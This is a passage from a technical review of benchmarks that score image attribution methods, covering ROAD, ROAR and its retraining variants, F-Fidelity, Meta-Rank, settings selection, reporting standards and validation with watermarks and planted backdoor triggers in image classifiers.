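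The large patches may not fully explain the steadier rankings, because this score also combines both removal orders, which makes rankings steadier on its own. Wang and Wang also didn't test ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels.

The ranking also depends on which model output the score uses. On ResNet-18 with a zero fill, Grad-CAM ranks first when the score uses probabilities, but IBA ranks first when it uses raw class scores. IBA adds noise inside the network to find the regions needed for the prediction.

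Wang and Wang prefer LeRF to MoRF because a MoRF test rewards anything that lowers the output, including distribution shift. Blücher and colleagues prefer MoRF for realistic fills, but Wang and Wang used crude ones, so the two preferences don't really conflict. Both papers favour scoring by the difference between the two orders.

### Combining 26 rankings into one

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta-Rank, the benchmark that ranks gradient × input first. Meta-Rank ranks the same eight methods separately for each combination of dataset, network and removal order. It uses thirteen pairs of dataset and network, each in MoRF and LeRF order, which gives 26 rankings.

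To combine them, Meta-Rank counts how often each method beats each other method and converts the share into log-odds. A method that wins 20 of the 26 contests against a rival has log-odds of ln(20/6), or 1.20. Meta-Rank then looks for one score per method such that the difference between any two scores equals their log-odds. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are 28 equations for eight scores, and in general they can't all hold exactly. (If one method wins all 26 contests against another, the odds are infinite, and the formula needs a correction.)

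Gradient × input scores 2.32, Integrated Gradients 2.07 and DeepLift 1.08. The other five methods score below zero, with Deconvolution lowest at −3.97. The eight scores add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of these eight. Gradient × input's lead over Integrated Gradients is very small, equivalent to winning about 15 out of 26 contests.

Duan and colleagues also measured how well the separate rankings agreed, and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong:

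| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with a VGG-19 but came third from last on food photographs with the same type of network. Rankings changed much less during training. For a ResNet-18 on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds of training were nearly the same as after 200.

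The first two rows of the table aren't necessarily evidence against the test, since the correct ranking can differ between networks. Changing the dataset also changes the network, because each dataset needs its own trained weights. Only the comparisons of removal order keep the network fixed, and none of them shows strong agreement.

Four contests also used ROAD's fill, and none of the six correlations between their rankings was strong. Duan and colleagues conclude that ROAD does no better than simple removal on more varied networks and datasets. Only two of the six correlations measure the kind of consistency ROAD was meant to improve, which is agreement between MoRF and LeRF on the same network. Still, the result is unsurprising because MoRF and LeRF didn't agree closely in ROAD's original experiments either.

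Duan and colleagues expect the bias from removing pixels to even out as they add more varied contests. Averaging reduces errors that differ between contests, but not errors common to all of them. Meta-Rank ranks and removes individual pixels, and in Wang and Wang's 2022 experiments, removing scattered pixels did more damage than removing compact patches. All 26 contests may therefore favour methods with scattered top pixels, such as gradient × input. Scattered pixels have no such advantage in the TRACE benchmark, which removes whole patches.

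This is probably the main reason the two benchmarks disagree, though they also differ in other ways. A benchmark that removes patches has to pool the pixel scores within each patch. If it sums the signed scores, positive and negative ones can cancel, which would hurt gradient × input in particular.

### Choosing settings to favour a method

Someone who wants a particular result can adjust the settings of one benchmark instead of choosing between two published ones. Wickstrøm and colleagues varied three settings that researchers commonly choose for themselves: the number of pixels removed per step (three values), what replaced them (two kinds of noise or a blur) and whether to normalise the attribution map. They searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals. The methods were LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random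 subsets of the input.

On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three could come first. Lower scores are better:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (common settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Saliency still ranked first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet after the search, although on ImageNet the search reduced the differences between the methods to less than 1%.

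A second search chose evaluation settings to improve one method's score, without regard to the others. It lowered LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of that drop may not be a real improvement, because the scores seem to be sums over the removal steps, and removing 56 pixels per step instead of 28 halves the number of steps. Normalisation should matter even less, unless it drops the signs of the attributions and so changes the order of the pixels.

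As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks. LRP has the best average (0.29), followed by KernelSHAP (0.31) and Saliency (0.41). These averages are hard to reconcile with the individual results. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency has the best score in every comparison the paper prints, but the worst average rank. The combinations it doesn't print may reverse the order, but then the search should have found them. Alternatively, higher values may indicate better ranks, contrary to what the paper states, which would make Saliency the most robust of the three.

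### How common software runs ROAD

Many researchers run ROAD from a package and accept its defaults. In Quantus, the user can set the removal percentages, the noise and whether to ignore the signs of the attribution scores, but not the removal order. To reverse it, a user would have to reverse the map first, for example by changing the sign of every score. The percentages default to "None", which leaves the choice to the package's code, so a paper that reports "default settings" also needs to give the package version.

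Quantus's other removal tests have different defaults. The region perturbation test removes blocks 8 pixels wide in MoRF order and fills them with black. The IROF test removes irregular segments and fills them with the mean. Two people who both evaluated faithfulness with Quantus may therefore have used different fills, removal units and scores.

The *Introduction* to pytorch-grad-cam, a package for Grad-CAM and related methods, shows a MoRF test at "percentile 75" and a combined score averaged over percentiles 20, 40, 60 and 80. The percentile could be the share of pixels removed or the threshold above which pixels are removed, so "75" could mean removing three quarters of the image or one quarter. The combined score is the same either way, because both readings remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels across the four tests.

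The combined score is (LeRF − MoRF)/2. This is half of the difference that Domeniconi and colleagues used, and it has no counterpart in the original ROAD paper, which reported the two orders separately. For the sheep photograph from the start, the differences at 25%, 50% and 75% removed are 0.46, 0.63 and 0.49. The same two curves can then give three different scores:

| Way of combining the orders | Score |
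|---|---|
| Area between the curves | 0.395 |
| Average over the three levels | 0.527 |
| Half of that average, as in pytorch-grad-cam | 0.263 |

None of these is wrong, but readers can't compare two papers without knowing which one each used. The mednet package, which builds on pytorch-grad-cam, avoids part of the problem by returning the MoRF, LeRF and combined scores together.

### A ROAD result from October 2026

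Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, introduce an attribution method for satellite pictures, SSI, which scores each colour or infrared band separately in each cell of a grid. They tested it with ROAD on a network that maps burn scars from six bands. With an 8 × 8 grid, there are 384 pieces to remove. These are five of the nine methods they compared:

| Method | LeRF (higher is better) | MoRF (lower is better) |
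|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.657 ± 0.010 | 0.1143 ± 0.0058 |
| MC-Owen | 0.629 ± 0.009 | 0.1275 ± 0.0058 |
| RISE | 0.624 ± 0.010 | 0.1293 ± 0.0067 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 ± 0.010 | 0.1316 ± 0.0058 |
| FullGrad | 0.527 ± 0.015 | 0.2337 ± 0.0138 |

All nine methods rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF is 1. This is much higher than in ROAD's original experiments, though it comes from only one dataset and one network. SSI computes its scores by replacing pieces with a constant, so ranking first under a different fill is somewhat stronger evidence than ranking first in a deletion test that uses the same constant.

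Ma and colleagues' reporting is good in some respects. They give both orders and a spread for every score, and they write that ROAD is meant to reduce some of the artefacts of removal "rather than eliminate every distribution-shift effect", which is more careful than much of the earlier literature.

But their description is too incomplete for anyone to repeat the test. They don't give the removal percentages, the noise level or the number of pictures, or explain how they adapted ROAD's fill, which estimates whole pixels, to the removal of a single band. They also call the ± figures "reported variability" without saying whether these measure differences between pictures, repeated runs or something else.

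In the middle of the ranking, RISE and Integrated Gradients differ by 0.001 in LeRF order, and each score has a spread of 0.010. These separate spreads aren't enough to judge whether the methods are tied, because both methods explain the same pictures and their scores may rise and fall together. If they do, the difference between the scores could be much more certain than either score. The spread of the difference, calculated picture by picture, would be a better measure of that certainty.

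### What a reproducible report has to state

Each of these cases points to something that a reader needs to know:

- **The removed unit.** State whether it is a pixel, patch or band, and how pixel scores became patch scores, including what happened to negative ones.
- **The fill.** Give its noise level and the version of the software, since defaults can change.
- **The shares removed.** Give them as shares of the picture, not as percentiles.
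- **The output.** Accuracy, probability and raw class scores can lead to different rankings.
- **Both removal orders.** Report them separately, with the formula for any combined score.
- **The network and pictures.** Identify the trained weights and say how many pictures the test used.
- **The spread.** Say what varied, and give the spread of the differences between methods.
- **The settings tried.** Say how many combinations the researchers ran and when they chose the one they report.

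Readers need to know how many settings the researchers tried, even when the final settings are fully described. Suppose three methods are equally good and each setting independently ranks them at random. Someone who tries nine settings has a 97% chance of finding at least one that puts a chosen method first. Real settings give related results, so the true chance is lower, but a reader can't judge it without knowing the number tried.

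## Checking the scores against adapted models and planted features

Reporting all the settings lets other researchers reproduce a ROAD or DiffID result, but a reproducible result can still be wrong. To check whether a score ranks attribution maps correctly, we need to compare it with something independent.

We can adapt the model to the altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and see whether the ranking changes. We can also train a model that has to rely on a particular feature, such as a watermark, so we know which pixels a faithful map should highlight.

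### How ROAR goes wrong with negative scores

ROAR adapts the model by training a new one, but its results are often hard to believe. Cai and colleagues used it to test plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. All three methods did worse than a random ranking on every dataset, though in one case the gap was only 0.5 points.

They blame the negative scores that many methods give to pixels that count against the class. MoRF removes these pixels last, although they may contain a lot of information about the class.

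Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 pictures each. Horns are visible in 60 goat pictures, 20 sheep pictures and no others. They are mainly evidence for a goat, so a map gives them a high score in the goat pictures and a negative score in the sheep pictures. ROAR therefore removes the goats' horns and leaves the sheep's:

| | Sheep with visible horns | Goats with visible horns | Chance that a horned animal is a sheep |
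|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| After removal | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A new network can now use horns to recognise sheep. The information horns give about whether a picture shows a sheep rises from about 0.012 bits to 0.069 bits. The map described the original model correctly, but it gets a poor score because accuracy stays high.

Features shared between classes can become more informative in this way, but they don't always. Cai and colleagues' proof that they always do relies on an approximation that is valid only for small changes. As a counterexample, suppose there are three equally common classes, and horns appear on every goat, 2% of sheep and no cows. Before removal, horns almost rule out a sheep. Removing the goats' horns eliminates that clue, and the information that horns give about whether an animal is a sheep falls from 0.21 bits to 0.01.

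A pixel that supports the class can also get a negative score. Classifiers turn raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a pixel that raises the raw score for "sheep" can still lower the probability of sheep by raising another class's score more. If three classes start with equal scores and a pixel adds 1 to sheep, 2 to goat and 0 to cow, the probability of sheep falls from 33% to 24%. A faithful map of that probability will have negative scores on the sheep itself. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the negative pixels in a handwritten 7 form a 1.

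Class information leakage, where the shape of the removed region reveals the class, could also keep accuracy high after retraining. But when they ranked pixels by the absolute value of the score, accuracy in one example was 6% below that of random removal. Leakage should have kept accuracy high there too, so this supports their explanation in at least that case.

### Keeping the top pixels and training less

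Cai and colleagues' remedy is to remove the lowest-ranked pixels and train on the rest, so a good map should now give high accuracy. They call this KEAR, for Keep and Retrain, and also propose two versions that need less computation. KAFT fine-tunes the original model, continuing its training briefly on 20% of the training pictures. KAFT-C uses 10% of the pictures and changes only the final layer, which turns the features found by the rest of the network into class scores.

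These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Test | Random ranking | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 63.34% | 74.05% | 84.16% | 79.54% |
| KEAR (higher is better) | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| KAFT (higher is better) | 42.17% | 46.35% | 62.52% | 69.99% |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | 19.12% | 19.81% | 23.89% | 31.57% |

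All three versions that keep the top pixels rank the methods in the same order. In the first two rows, a network trained on the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks lowest was slightly more accurate than one trained on the 10% it ranks highest. Cai and colleagues suggest in their appendix that an effective method should show the opposite, and by that standard both SmoothGrad and plain gradients fail on CIFAR-10.

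KEAR removes most of the distribution shift, but like ROAR it tests a new model, which can use evidence that the original did not use. Because KEAR uses LeRF order, leakage through the mask would raise a map's score.

KAFT-C stays closest to the original model because it adapts only the final layer. The earlier layers still respond to the altered pictures as they did before, so any damage from unfamiliar holes remains in the features they pass on. This may partly explain the low accuracies in the bottom row.

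According to Cai and colleagues, KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR because it uses a tenth of the pictures for a tenth of the training rounds. In their small experiments, ten rounds replaced 30, 80 or 300, so the same calculation gives speedups of 30, 80 or 300 times. KAFT-C is still much slower than ROAD, since it needs maps for thousands of training pictures and a separate fine-tuning run for each method and removal level.

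They did not test ROAD, though they criticise how it fills in removed pixels. They argue that a test should replace these pixels with the attribution method's own baseline, such as the black image from which Integrated Gradients starts. This is reasonable for Integrated Gradients, but it also favours that method over plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which have no baseline.

### What counts as the right ranking?

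Cai and colleagues had no known ranking to check their tests against. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, because of the theory behind each method. They concluded that ROAR was distorted because its results contradicted this order, and they took KAFT-C's agreement with the order on the small datasets as evidence for KAFT-C.

The expectation then failed on ImageNet. The measure for each method was the area between two accuracy curves, one from KAFT-C and one from a version that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. On a ResNet50, the area was 21.50 for Integrated Gradients and 9.58 for SmoothGrad. On SwinT, a transformer-based classifier, it was only 3.31 for Integrated Gradients and 14.43 for SmoothGrad.

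This time they blamed the attribution method. One of their explanations is that contributions can cancel along the path from the baseline to the picture. For the function (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², moving both inputs together from 0 to 1 never changes the output, so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

That may have happened on SwinT, but they didn't test it. If we can take a surprising result as evidence against either the test or the attribution method, depending on which we trusted beforehand, we can't use it to judge whether the test works.

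### Fine-tuning once on random holes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model without showing it any attribution masks. It fine-tunes one copy on pictures with randomly chosen pixels removed, then uses that copy to score every attribution method. Random holes contain no information about the class, so the copy can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

The test also limits how many pixels it removes. If a map highlights *s* of the *d* pixels in a picture, the number removed from the highlighted region is

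min(α*s*, β*d*),

where α is the share of the region that the test would like to remove and β is the largest share of a picture removed during fine-tuning. For example, suppose that a picture has 1,000 pixels, the map highlights 400, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Half the highlighted pixels would be 200, but the limit is 100, so the test removes 100 at random from the 400. It repeats this with different random choices and averages the results.

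F-Fidelity requires one fine-tuning run per model, however many attribution methods it scores. The paper's main experiments compare it with ROAR and with two tests of the original model, but not with ROAD.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that the altered pictures stay within the distribution the copy has learned is true of the number of missing pixels, but not of their arrangement. Fine-tuning spreads the holes over the whole picture, while the test puts them all inside the highlighted region. With a Grad-CAM map, this can produce a dense cluster of holes that random masks almost never would.

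They tested the score by experiment, which is better than relying on theory. They started with a good map and made five worse versions by adding more and more random noise, so the correct order of the six maps was known. They computed the rank correlation between this order and the one each test gave. The table shows their results for removal from the top of the ranking, with the signs reversed so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact opposite. R-Fidelity is an earlier score that removes pixels at random from the highlighted region but doesn't fine-tune the model.

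| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal, original model | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity, original model | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity, fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards. Leakage could explain this, because noise breaks up the revealing outline of the mask and leaves the retrained network less to learn from. Plain removal also did badly on these maps, perhaps for a different reason. Noise scatters the top pixels, and Wang and Wang found that scattered holes do extra damage to a fixed model.

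R-Fidelity got the order right in three of the four columns without any training. Most of the improvement over plain removal therefore came from removing fewer pixels, chosen at random, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. This is encouraging for scores that test the original model, though neither R-Fidelity nor plain removal fills in the removed pixels the way ROAD does.

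When the tests removed pixels from the bottom of the ranking instead, all four put the maps in the correct order in every column. Even ROAR did, after ranking two of the four sets backwards, so this half of the check seems too easy to tell a good score from a bad one.

The noise check has a more serious limit, because it only compares versions of one map. Suppose a score unfairly adds ten points to every Grad-CAM map because it favours compact patches. The order of the six Grad-CAM maps and the order of the six SmoothGrad-Squared maps wouldn't change, so the score would pass both tests. But it could still wrongly put Grad-CAM above SmoothGrad-Squared, which is the kind of comparison researchers use these scores for.

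Models that tolerate missing input may not need adaptation. On a set of film-review sentences, plain removal ranked all six maps correctly. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first removing random parts of the input and measuring how far accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, a simple removal test should be enough.

### Making a model rely on a watermark

Comparing attribution methods fairly requires knowing which features the model uses. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class doesn't guarantee this, because the model could ignore the watermark and keep using the animal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds. Its designers had assumed that a trained model would rely on the background, but a model could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background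 alone or both.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by changing the labels as well as the pictures:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Keep each label with probability *r* and otherwise swap it for the other one.
3. Add a watermark to every picture that now has the first label.
4. Train a model on the result.

If *r* is 0.5, the new labels are unrelated to the birds. A model that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 50%, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. With 200 test pictures, the chance of reaching 95% by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

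One test used 100 ResNet-34 models trained on images altered with watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, or changes to brightness or hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these models nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. On average, it put 69% of its attribution inside a region covering 40% of the picture, where a random map would put 40%.

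The methods often highlighted the watermark when it was present but missed the empty corner when it was absent. A picture without a watermark belongs to the second class *because* the corner is empty, so a faithful map should highlight that corner. For the same reason, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, both places have to count as correct in every picture. A model might use only the top and assign pictures with no watermark there to the second class.

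These tests evaluate attribution methods rather than the scores that rank them. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking any new measure of attribution quality on cases with known answers before using it on natural data. ROAD and DiffID came later, and both could have been checked this way when they were introduced.

### A hidden trigger and a clean copy

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a backdoor to plant a feature that the network should rely on. They add a faint pattern, called the trigger, to some training pictures and label them with a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures normally, but almost always predicts the target class when the trigger is present. On CIFAR-10 with a half-transparent trigger, it predicted the target class for nearly all triggered pictures,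 while a normal network did so for 0.8% of them. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

They set four conditions for a fair test:

- The model must not change during the test.
- The altered pictures must stay close to the training data.
- There must be a known correct attribution.
- The score must respond when the map gets better or worse.

ROAR breaks the first condition by training new models. Deletion tests break the second by putting holes in the pictures. The backdoor test meets it much better because every triggered picture has a clean copy, so there is no need to invent a fill. If *x̃* is the triggered picture, *x* the clean copy and *S* a mask with 1 at the map's top pixels, the test picture is

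*x̂* = *x̃* ⊙ (1 − *S*) + *x* ⊙ *S*.

The clean pixels solve a problem that ROAD's fill can only reduce, because they look natural and contain none of the evidence the researchers planted. But the test picture may still contain trigger fragments that the network did not see in training, and Yang and colleagues concede that some distribution shift remains.

The two main metrics are the attack success rate and trigger recall. The attack success rate is the share of pictures still assigned to the target class after the replacement, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map ranks near the top. If a trigger covers 500 pixels and a map's top 500 include 400 of them, its recall is 80%. (A third metric checks whether the output for the original class recovers as the output for the target class falls.)

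The two metrics can disagree, and recall is the less reliable one. Suppose that the network recognises the trigger from only a quarter of its pixels. A faithful map that highlights just that quarter has a recall of 25%, but replacing those pixels stops the attack completely. Unexpectedly, attribution methods did not locate clearer triggers any better than faint ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a clear trigger requires less fine-tuning of the network's weights. It might also be because the network can recognise a clear trigger from a small part, so that maps lose recall for leaving out pixels that the network doesn't need.

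The tests covered nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while methods that add up gradients along a path did best on GTSRB and gave steadier results overall. SmoothGrad and AGI were best at locating the planted trigger, and Grad-CAM and FullGrad generally did worse. A small trigger may be especially hard to locate with Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

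The settings mattered here too. Gradient methods did better with absolute scores, so Yang and colleagues used those for gradient methods and signed scores for the others. They chose these settings on the same benchmark they used to compare the methods. They also contradict themselves about what the path methods explain, giving raw class scores in the main text and probabilities in an appendix.

Peiyu Yang, Naveed Akhtar and Ajmal Mian also wrote the DiffID paper, and the nine methods include their own LPI. The benchmark paper describes DiffID and ROAD as tests that still alter the input distribution, but it doesn't run either on the backdoored networks. It therefore doesn't validate DiffID, and we don't know whether either test would rank the nine methods in the same order as the attack success rate does.

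### What carries over to an ordinary model

In most natural pictures, several regions carry the same evidence. Take the classifier that recognises sheep by their fleece alone, although the legs would do just as well. One map correctly highlights the fleece, while another wrongly highlights the legs. If we keep only the highlighted pixels and there are two equally common classes, the accuracies could be:

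| Model tested | Fleece map | Legs map |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with a harmless fill | 100% | 50% |
| New model (KEAR) | 100% | 100% |
| New final layer (KAFT-C), earlier layers ignore legs | 100% | 50% |
| New final layer (KAFT-C), earlier layers detect legs | 100% | 100% |

Only the original model reliably exposes the wrong map. KAFT-C also exposes it if the earlier layers don't detect legs. But those layers may detect legs even if the original model doesn't use them in its decision, and a new final layer can then start to use them. F-Fidelity's copy could change in a similar way, since training with missing pixels encourages a network to use whatever evidence is left. The change might be small, though, because scattered single-pixel holes rarely hide a whole fleece.

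If ROAD and an adapted model disagree, then, ROAD may be the one that is right.

Planted features avoid this problem by removing the redundancy, but that also makes them unlike ordinary evidence. Zhou and colleagues' setting *r* shows what happens when some of it returns. They used Shapley values to calculate how much of a near-perfect model's accuracy should be credited to the watermark, assuming that the watermark alone is enough for full accuracy. If *a* is the accuracy that the model could reach from the bird alone, the watermark's share is 1.5 − *a*. Since *a* can't be higher than *r* (for *r* of at least 0.5), this gives a minimum:

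| Labels kept (*r*) | Highest accuracy from the bird alone | Watermark's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% to 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% to 100% |

The last row is an ordinary dataset with a watermark added. The correct answer is a range, because the labels no longer force the model to ignore the bird. A map that gives the watermark 55% of the attribution and one that gives it 95% could each be right for a different model, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which model we have.

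A planted feature can still help find faults in a score. Researchers could take a backdoored network and draw maps of known quality, such as one that covers the whole trigger, one that covers half of it and one that misses it. If ROAD or DiffID ranked these in the wrong order, we would have good reason to distrust it on natural pictures too. The *Where's Waldo?* experiment came close to this test for the combined version of ROAD, but its maps came from real attribution methods, so their shape and accuracy varied together.

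Researchers could also use drawn maps to test directly for the bias toward certain mask shapes. They could draw two maps that mark the same number of trigger pixels but differ in where the wrongly marked pixels fall, with one map marking a single patch of background and the other marking scattered specks. If the network ignores the background, a fair score should be about the same for both maps. To test redundancy, researchers could train a network on two triggers, either of which is enough to produce the target class, and add both to the test pictures. A faithful map would highlight both triggers, and replacing only one with clean pixels should leave the output almost unchanged.
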